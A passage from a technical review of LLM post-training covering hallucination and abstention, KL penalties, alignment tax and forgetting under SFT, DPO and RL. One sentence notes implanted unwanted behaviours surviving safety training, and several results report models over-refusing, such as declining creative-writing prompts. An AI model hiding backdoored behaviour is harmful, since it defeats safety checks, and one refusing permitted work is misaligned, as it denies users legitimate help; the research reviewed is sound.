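Here $s_i$ is the training signal for question $x_i$, which is an example answer in SFT and a reward in reinforcement learning. An experiment tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions also approached an even spread. When those training answers were half B and half C, its guesses moved towards the same split. On those training answers, a model that ignores the questions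 has an average loss of 0.69 if it gives B and C equal probability, compared with 1.39 if it spreads probability evenly over all four options.

The team replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on questions chosen without regard to familiarity, the model gave that answer just as often to familiar questions. SFT can therefore teach a model to admit ignorance, but the "I don't know" examples have to use questions that are unfamiliar to that particular model.

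In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model on new facts affects its knowledge of old ones. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each question with ten sets of worked examples, and called a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then ran SFT on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

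The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best score on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm to its accuracy. By 50 epochs it had learned them all, and accuracy on other questions had fallen roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably known dropped from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%.

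Changing the labels to "I don't know" on the half of a dataset that the model did not already know gave a better balance of right and wrong answers. At the early stopping point, the model trained on these labels answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right. Over all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions, but they note that Meta took such findings into account in Llama 3 by matching its SFT examples to what the model already knew.

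Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the test to long answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. A stronger model splits each SFT answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
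4. The stronger model rewrites the SFT answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on three datasets with different shares of known claims. With only known claims, Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the factual claims in the model's biographies, and the model declined to write 214 of the 500 requested. With half known and half unknown, Wikipedia supported 39.5% and the model declined 13. With only unknown claims, Wikipedia supported 39.1% and the model declined 4. All three datasets contained the same number of example refusals, so the model learned to refuse widely only when the other examples no longer taught it to state things it didn't know.

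### When new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) think a model loses known facts because new facts interfere with similar ones it already stores, and they doubt that a guessing habit explains the loss. To separate the two explanations, they taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the rest had random codes for names. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so if a guessing habit were the cause, both should have led to the same loss of known facts.

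After training on a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily as the new names became more similar to real ones in the base model's internal representations, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

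This doesn't rule out the guessing habit, because the two explanations mostly concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count questions that the model answered correctly before SFT, while Kang and colleagues study questions it could never answer. The relabelling test by Gekhman and colleagues is consistent with both explanations, since changing an answer to "I don't know" removes both the new fact and the example of guessing.

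A preference stage that rewards admitting ignorance could teach the model to say "I don't know" when SFT has damaged its knowledge of a fact, but that wouldn't restore the fact. Kaplan and colleagues prevent most of the damage during SFT by adding a KL penalty towards a copy of the model saved after one epoch on known facts. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Updating only the attention layers also protected known facts, but the model learned almost no new ones.

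### Rewarding "I don't know"

Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on how the reward treats an admission of ignorance. Kang and colleagues trained a model with PPO on multiple-choice questions, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, a guess earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

A random choice among four options scores −1.75 on average. When abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was the better option, and the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering was the better option only above 60% confidence, and the model learned to abstain.

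Many rewards for checkable tasks give one score for a right answer and another for everything else. *TruthRL* (2025) shows that, under GRPO, such a reward doesn't favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer to the same question, because both score −1. In its experiments, this reward soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, while abstention persisted under a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

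The three-level reward can make a model abstain too often. If four of eight answers to a question are wrong (−1 each) and four are abstentions (0 each), the average reward is −0.5, so training makes abstaining more likely. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups can lead a model to abstain on almost everything early in training. Once all eight answers are abstentions, they all score 0 and the model stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned to answer it correctly with more training.

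For longer answers, Kang and colleagues used a reward model, itself a Llama 2 7B, that gave 2 points for each true statement and −3 for each false one. They trained one version on answers written by GPT-3.5. Many of these answers contained true statements that were unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar statements high scores. They trained another version on answers from Llama 2 7B itself, where unfamiliar statements were usually false. In biographies, 47% of statements were true after SFT, 53% after PPO with the version trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and 64% after PPO with the version trained on Llama's own. In plot summaries, the corresponding shares were 45%, 54% and 80%.

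All these rewards target factual accuracy. Training on general preferences may not improve accuracy and can reduce it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that Qwen3 models made more false statements in long answers after training on a language model's scores for overall quality. Training with a reward that penalised any factual error reduced false statements.

Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct to measure how much a complete pipeline repairs. The last column shows results on WildHalu, which has questions about 500 people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The percentages exclude refusals.

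| Olmo 3 7B after | Biographies declined, of 500 | Supported claims, biographies | Supported claims, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 9 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Official DPO | 200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Official RLVR | 229 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT on a small public dataset | 3 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| SFT on the same data after Recall Rewrite | 120 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

On biographies, DPO and RLVR cut unsupported claims from about 10,500 to 4,500, while supported claims rose slightly, and the model declined nearly half the requests. On WildHalu, these stages changed almost nothing, and SFT on rewritten answers did better than the full official pipeline. Nobody has yet tested whether preference training after Recall Rewrite would add to the gain.

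Training a model to admit ignorance also has drawbacks. After Recall Rewrite, Qwen3-4B gave about half as many supported facts in biographies as it did after ordinary SFT. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which did not call for factual accuracy.

### Whether preference training removes a behaviour

Even when preference training stops a behaviour, the model may keep the ability behind it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this in GPT-2 medium, a small model that they trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. Each layer of the model contains a block that adds together a fixed set of vectors in different amounts:

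$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ represents the text so far, $v_i$ is a vector that makes certain words more likely, and $k_i$ determines which texts activate $v_i$. The function $a$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If $x\cdot k_i$ goes from 2 to −3, $v_i$ no longer has much effect, although $v_i$ itself has not changed.

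Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments and used it to find the vectors in the language model that promote toxic words. DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed those vectors. Instead, small changes across many layers moved the residual stream $x$ away from the regions that activate them. The team brought the toxic language back by making the vectors easier to activate. The model had no SFT stage before DPO, so the experiment shows how preference training can suppress something learned in pre-training. Habits from SFT may behave differently.

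*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that Lee and colleagues' account is incomplete. Copying the activations of the toxic vectors from the DPO model into the original model, with everything else unchanged, reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore come from changes elsewhere, so the suppression is more widespread than Lee and colleagues thought. This doesn't show that DPO removed the underlying ability.

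What preference training leaves in place may also depend on the algorithm. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods on three model architectures. PPO and SimPO largely preserved the starting model's internal representations of preferences, while DPO often rotated or weakened them. This fits the larger shifts in opinion that Bhatia and colleagues saw with DPO on their synthetic pairs, although distorting a representation doesn't necessarily delete it. Researchers have also implanted unwanted behaviours in models and found that some survived later safety training.

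## How preference training erodes what supervised training taught

Preference training can also weaken abilities that a model already had. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers liked InstructGPT's answers more after PPO training, but that its scores on several standard benchmarks fell below GPT-3's. They called this loss of performance from alignment an "alignment tax".

### InstructGPT's benchmark losses

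The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pre-training mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
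| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

QuAC is the clearest case of PPO reversing a gain from SFT, since SFT raised the score by 3.4 points and the PPO model scored 12.8 points lower. In translation, SFT had already lowered the score by 4.9 points. On DROP without worked examples in the prompt, SFT caused most of the loss, with the score falling from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT and to 13.1 after PPO.

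The gap between the SFT and PPO columns is only a rough measure of what PPO did, because PPO started from separate SFT models, which had made two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pre-training data mixed in. The scoring may also exaggerate the losses, because the first three benchmarks measure an answer's word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", a full sentence containing those words gets only about half marks. PPO also improved some scores. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 27% after SFT to 75% after PPO.

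The remedy was to keep doing some pre-training during PPO. With $R$ for the reward after the KL penalty and $z$ for a piece of pre-training text, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

A weight $\gamma$ of 27.8 worked well for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. It reversed the decline in SQuADv2 scores and most of the decline on the other reading tests, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. But it doubled the training time, and when the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores again fell slightly below GPT-3's.

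Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without pre-training text. Even at β = 2, which is 100 times the default, the penalty didn't fully reverse the losses, and the reward dropped sharply. They used GPT-3 as the reference model, but using the SFT model instead gave similar results.

### Prompts that the KL penalty doesn't cover

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the prompts used in the preference stage. If those prompts contain no French, a change in how the model translates French adds nothing to the penalty. Training on other prompts can cause such a change because the model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt.

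Suppose one parameter affects the model's responses both to recipe requests, which appear in preference training, and to requests to translate French sentences, which don't. Training adjusts the parameter, raising the probability of a friendlier recipe from 50% to 60%. The same adjustment shifts the log-odds of a correct translation five times as far in the opposite direction, cutting its probability from 90% to about 55%. The KL divergence on the recipe prompt is only 0.02, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.002. The much larger change in French adds nothing to the penalty, which is computed only on prompts used in preference training.

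A higher β still gives some indirect protection because the parameters move less overall, but it holds back the recipe answers as much as everything else, which fits the sharp drop in reward at β = 2. Including pre-training text adds other kinds of text to the objective, so training can directly correct the damage on those kinds of text.

### A theorem about the SFT loss

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, study a simpler case, in which both stages use prompts from the same distribution. They assume that SFT has matched its data exactly, so that the model gives each answer the same probability as the data do. They also assume that reinforcement learning reaches the best policy under the KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, which multiplies each SFT probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking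 the negative logarithm and averaging over the SFT data shows how much the SFT loss rises:

$$C(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

Niu and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove that this is never negative. A shorter route is to rearrange the formula for the best policy, which gives $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}} - \log\pi_{\text{RL}} = \log Z - r/\beta$. The average of the left-hand side over the SFT model's answers is, by definition, a KL divergence:

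$$C(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The SFT loss therefore rises unless reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, $\log Z$ is 0.173 at β = 1 and the SFT model's average reward is 0.102, so the loss rises by about 0.07, from 0.33 to 0.40. At β = 0.3 it rises by 2.9.

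The SFT loss can rise while the answers improve. In the same example, the average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.28 at β = 1 and to 2.68 at β = 0.3, and the loss also rises more at β = 0.3. A model that matches its data exactly has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to its output distribution raises the loss, even one that corrects every mistake in the data.

The result also depends on the model matching the demonstrators' distribution exactly, which real SFT doesn't achieve. Suppose the demonstrators wrote A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, but SFT produced a model with the example's probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. Ideal reinforcement learning at β = 1 would then lower the SFT loss from 2.13 to 1.40, because it moves probability towards answers that SFT had made too rare.

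To test the theorem, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They ran two epochs of SFT, then GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct label and −1 for anything else. The loss on held-out SFT examples rose as soon as GRPO began and eventually exceeded the base model's. They don't report whether the labels became less accurate in this run. Some of the rise could have occurred because the model gave correct labels but worded them differently from the examples.

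When Niu and colleagues reversed the stages and ran SFT after reinforcement learning, accuracy ended at 67.2%, below the base model's 69.5%. Their second theorem is that SFT lowers the reward in this order, but they prove it by assuming that reward falls as the policy moves away from the one that reinforcement learning found. They conclude that developers should treat the two stages as one joint problem. Their theorems don't establish that, because a joint method also has to compromise when the two objectives favour different answers.

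### How much on-policy reinforcement learning forgets

Finding out whether a model has lost abilities requires tests on other tasks. Two groups taught instruction-tuned models something new, using either SFT or reinforcement learning, and ran such tests. In both studies a program checked the answers, and the models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability than those trained with SFT.

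In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO, the latter without a KL penalty. Stronger models wrote the SFT example answers for mathematics and chemistry. Because training settings that limit forgetting also limit learning, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. With GRPO, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. With SFT, they fell substantially, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop. The same difference appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

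*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its SFT data were correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, which included mathematics and safety. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
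|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following precise instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. SFT also hurt general chat. The Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training on number puzzles, 42.0% after training with GRPO, and zero after training with SFT.

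### Why a model's own answers keep it close to its starting point

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, a correct answer X 40% of the time and another correct answer Y 10% of the time. If training keeps only the correct samples and imitates them, the model moves towards giving X 80% of the time and Y 20%. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is 0.69, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that is always correct can have a lower one. SFT on the answers of a teacher who always writes Y would also make the model fully correct, but the divergence would be 2.30, because SFT moves the model towards the teacher's answer however rarely the model would have given it.

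They extend this to a whole training run, proving that with a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradient training ends at the closest fully correct policy the model can represent. The proof assumes a simpler kind of model than a neural network, so language models may tend towards this outcome but aren't guaranteed to reach it.

To test whether distance from the starting policy explains forgetting, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. Its new task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. It could answer with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were fully correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the starting policy, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%. When they chose SFT labels that minimised the divergence,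 SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

Chen and colleagues found a looser connection between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 across their own runs. Runs with larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers gave a divergence of 48 and a loss of 28.9 points, while SFT on its own earlier answers gave a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points. The correlation may understate the connection because it pools tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. But the connection can't be exact, because the divergence on one set of prompts doesn't determine what happens on others, as the recipe example shows.

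The two groups agree that sampling from the current policy matters most. GRPO differs from SFT in other ways too, and both groups tested some of these separately:

- **KL penalty.** Chen and colleagues removed it, and forgetting hardly changed except when Llama models learned to follow precise instructions.
- **Wrong answers.** Shenfeld and colleagues ran a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers, and it retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, which also pushes wrong answers down but used answers from other models, forgot about as much as SFT.
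- **Advantages.** Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with the older REINFORCE algorithm, which doesn't compare each reward with an average. It usually learned less but forgot almost as little.

Training data generated by the model also have to be refreshed during training. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they ran SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before training began. When they generated new answers at the start of each epoch, the model reached the same accuracy as with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Generating answers once per epoch takes less compute than sampling at every step, as GRPO does.

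On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's PPO also learned from its own samples and still lost benchmark performance, and in experiments by Jin and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone removed most of a model's safety score. The distance the policy has to move may be part of the reason. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far from anything the policy already produced. A learned reward model can keep moving the policy further away as long as the score rises, whereas training with a program that checks answers stops changing the policy on a prompt once every sample is correct. Neither group tested a reward fitted to human preferences, so the small losses they found may not carry over to RLHF.

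### Training on one preference after another

The SimPO results suggest that DPO may have similar problems, since it also usually trains on fixed pairs. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one DPO stage follows another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on one preference and then on a second, using the first-stage model as the reference for the second stage. The four datasets included Anthropic's human comparisons and UltraFeedback's language-model ratings.

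The table shows how well the first preference survived. Each percentage is the share of held-out pairs on which the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original Llama model does, so 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | First preference, after stage 1 | First preference, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
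| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| | Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Compatible preferences reinforced each other. On UltraFeedback, training only on honesty raised the instruction-following score to 85.8%, and the second stage raised both the honesty and instruction-following scores. Strong preferences also persisted better than weak ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness held steady after training on helpfulness, but helpfulness fell about ten points when the order was reversed. In all other cases the first preference weakened, though it never fell back to 50%.

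An average can hide such losses. In that reverse-order run, the average lead of the more helpful answers doubled during the second stage, even though the share of pairs in which they led fell by ten percentage points. Large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others.

The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the first stage also shows that a single round of preference training can weaken a preference that earlier training had produced. After training only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the figure for helpfulness was 38.1%, which means that on most pairs the model was less inclined than the original to favour the more helpful answer.

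Bhandari and colleagues checked whether training on the second preference pushed the parameters directly against the first. The gradients for the two preferences were almost at right angles in all eight runs, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, which suggests indirect side effects more than direct conflict. Small effects can still add up over a few hundred updates, and the team measured only the LoRA parameters. They also scored fixed pairs of answers rather than new answers from the models, so a weaker measured preference may not always mean worse behaviour.

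### Replay, distillation and weight averaging

Developers mainly use three methods to limit or repair forgetting. Replay mixes earlier kinds of data into later training, as InstructGPT did with pre-training text. Distillation uses earlier checkpoints as teachers for the latest model. Weight averaging combines the parameters of several checkpoints and needs no further training.

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples from 2026. MAI-Thinking-1's developers kept some science and coding data in a final round of reinforcement learning devoted mostly to safety and style. GLM-5's developers used distillation as a final step to recover abilities that had weakened during earlier stages. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nvidia used the highest-scoring checkpoint in each category as the teacher for that category.

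Wang and colleagues then compared the three methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, training it in turn on mathematics, answering questions with a search tool, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. The mathematics and instruction stages used only reinforcement learning, while the other two began with SFT. All the rewards came from automatic checks.

The shop stage did the most damage, lowering the mathematics score from 23.3 to 6.0 and the search score from 45.2 to 14.6. That stage combined SFT with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which was responsible. SFT is the more likely cause because it typically changed the parameters three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. The last stage, which used only reinforcement learning, brought the search score back up to 33.5 but lowered the shop score from 34.0 to 29.6.

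They applied each method as follows:

- **Distillation.** They used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, as Xiaomi's developers did, with the final model as the student. The checkpoint from the end of each stage was the teacher for that stage's prompts.
- **Replay.** They trained a separate specialist from the base model for each task, collected its successful answers, and ran SFT on all of them together, starting from the final model.
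- **Weight averaging.** They took the plain average of the parameters of the four checkpoints.

| | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the task's own stage | 25.8 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 84.8 |
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| With distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| With replay | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| With weight averaging | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
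| With separate adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Distillation gave the best balance of the three, recovering all of the search score and most of the mathematics score with little loss elsewhere. This fits the case for on-policy data, because the model learns from corrections to its own answers. Ordinary distillation, however, collapsed on the search task because it drove the model towards a single way of searching where the teacher gave weight to several. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding a second loss on tokens where the teacher was uncertain, which rewards the model for keeping the teacher's alternatives.

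Replay recovered slightly more mathematics and search ability but badly damaged instruction-following. This form of replay is another round of SFT on other models' answers, so it can cause the same forgetting it is meant to repair. InstructGPT mixed old data into reinforcement learning instead, which may be safer, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

Weight averaging did worst on the shop task. Two of the four checkpoints were saved before the shop stage and scored about 2 on that task, so a plain average dilutes what the later two had learned. Giving the later checkpoints more weight might improve the shop score but would recover less of the mathematical ability.

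The last row of the table shows Wang and colleagues' own method, which avoids merging everything into one set of parameters. They start from a model trained on the replay data, freeze it, and train a small LoRA adapter for each task with reinforcement learning. The system then chooses an adapter based on the tools and instructions it is given. The method came close to the separate specialists on search, the shop and instruction-following, with a larger gap in mathematics. However, it had an extra round of reinforcement learning that the other methods didn't. It also depends on recognising the task, which is easy when each task has its own tools. Wang and colleagues haven't tested it on conversations that change task midway or need several skills at once.

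## When the combined pipeline does worse than a simpler one

A model can lose something at each stage of training and still outperform one trained more simply. To test whether a stage is worth keeping, researchers can train copies of the same model with SFT alone, with preference training or reinforcement learning alone, and with both. In such comparisons, Olmo 3's developers found that each stage improved on the results of the one before, while several teams working on models that interpret images got better results by leaving SFT out.

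### Olmo 3's stages

Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO with more SFT as ways to continue training a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think after its initial SFT. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote one answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote another. DPO always treated the larger model's answer as preferred, so no person or judging model compared the two. The additional SFT used the larger model's answers.

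| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 40.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

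More SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven. DPO lowered the other three, MMLU, IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks), and it lowered the IFEval score slightly more than the extra SFT did.

The developers suspect that Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than the original SFT data, most of which came from another model, QwQ-32B. Yet Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, so training on its answers may still have been useful. The switch to a different teacher's style could also have caused the decline.

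DPO should be less affected by such a switch. Its update subtracts the gradient for the rejected answer from the gradient for the chosen one, so habits that the two Qwen3 models share should largely cancel out. The difference in quality remains, and it is large because Qwen3-0.6B averages only 35.1. The developers call this approach delta learning, and it assumes that the gap between the two answers matters more than how good either one is.

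The developers then ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT model and from the DPO model. The average was 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three. RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points after it, so the gains from DPO and RLVR are nearly additive. Each figure comes from a single run. They report that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after RLVR. The SFT model scored slightly higher on IFEval (82.8 against 82.3) and on a set of logic puzzles (63.1 against 62.9), but differences that small are within the usual variation between runs.

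The DPO model had a higher pass@k than the SFT model on AIME problems for up to 32 attempts, even though its next-token predictions were more concentrated, which might suggest less variety for reinforcement learning to work with.

A longer final stage of reinforcement learning reversed one gain from DPO. In the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 69.1% after SFT to 78.6% after DPO. It then fell to 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1% after 2,300, the same as after SFT. Between 750 and 2,300 steps, the AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The full pipeline was clearly better for mathematics and instructions, but the model after DPO was the best of the four checkpoints for general chat.

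All these runs began with SFT, so they don't show whether Olmo 3 needed it. In the budget study by Raghavendra and colleagues, DPO without SFT did much worse on mathematics.

### Imitated reasoning in vision-language models

In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the recipe for text-only reasoning models also works for models that answer questions about images. They needed worked solutions for SFT, but their teacher model, DeepSeek R1, couldn't process images, so they had GPT-4o describe each image and R1 reason from the description. GPT-3.5 then removed phrases such as references to the caption, and an automatic check discarded solutions with wrong answers.

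They ran SFT on 25,000 of these solutions, then GRPO on about 25,000 other questions. During GRPO, programs scored most of the answers, and a reward model scored the answers to 3,000 open-ended questions. The table shows averages over six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

| Starting model | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | 30.7 | 25.7 |

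The instruction-tuned model had scored 28.8 before any of this training, so the two-stage pipeline lowered its score by 9 points. Even SFT on only 5,000 solutions lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B's result after GRPO by 13.5% on average.

SFT on 10,000 solutions raised the model's average reward at the start of GRPO to about 0.20, compared with 0.05 without SFT. But by the end of GRPO, the model with SFT had reached only about 0.35, while the model without it had reached 0.5. Comparing the two only in the first few steps would therefore have led a developer to choose the worse model.

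The team's explanation is that SFT teaches "pseudo reasoning", in which the model copies R1's hesitations and self-corrections without checking anything. Their figures suggest that the self-corrections weren't the main cause. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 31.8 before SFT. Its score fell to 21.3 after SFT on 55,000 solutions with self-correction phrases, and to 21.6 after SFT on 25,000 solutions without them. After SFT on 126,000 solutions without them, it fell to 12.7.

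After SFT on the largest dataset, the Qwen2.5-VL models' scores fell by nearly 98% on two of the benchmarks. That could mean that the scoring program couldn't read many of their answers, or that SFT changed the models too aggressively. GRPO also lasted only 49 steps, which left little time to recover the lost performance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this SFT stage, but weaker evidence against SFT for vision-language models in general.

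Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, came closer to a fair comparison, because they used the same 34,000 visual questions for SFT and GRPO, and their SFT answers came from a model that could process the images. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 text-only solutions from R1, then used it to generate eight answers to each visual question and kept the shortest correct one. In GRPO, the reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format.

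| | Average of five benchmarks | MathVision | MathVerse | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.3 | 26.1 | 42.3 | 63.2 |
| SFT alone | 51.4 | 29.7 | 47.2 | 60.8 |
| GRPO alone | 55.1 | 29.0 | 52.1 | 66.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 51.4 | 29.3 | 47.1 | 60.9 |

GRPO added 4.8 points to the starting model's average and nothing to the SFT model's. Reducing SFT from four epochs to one didn't help.

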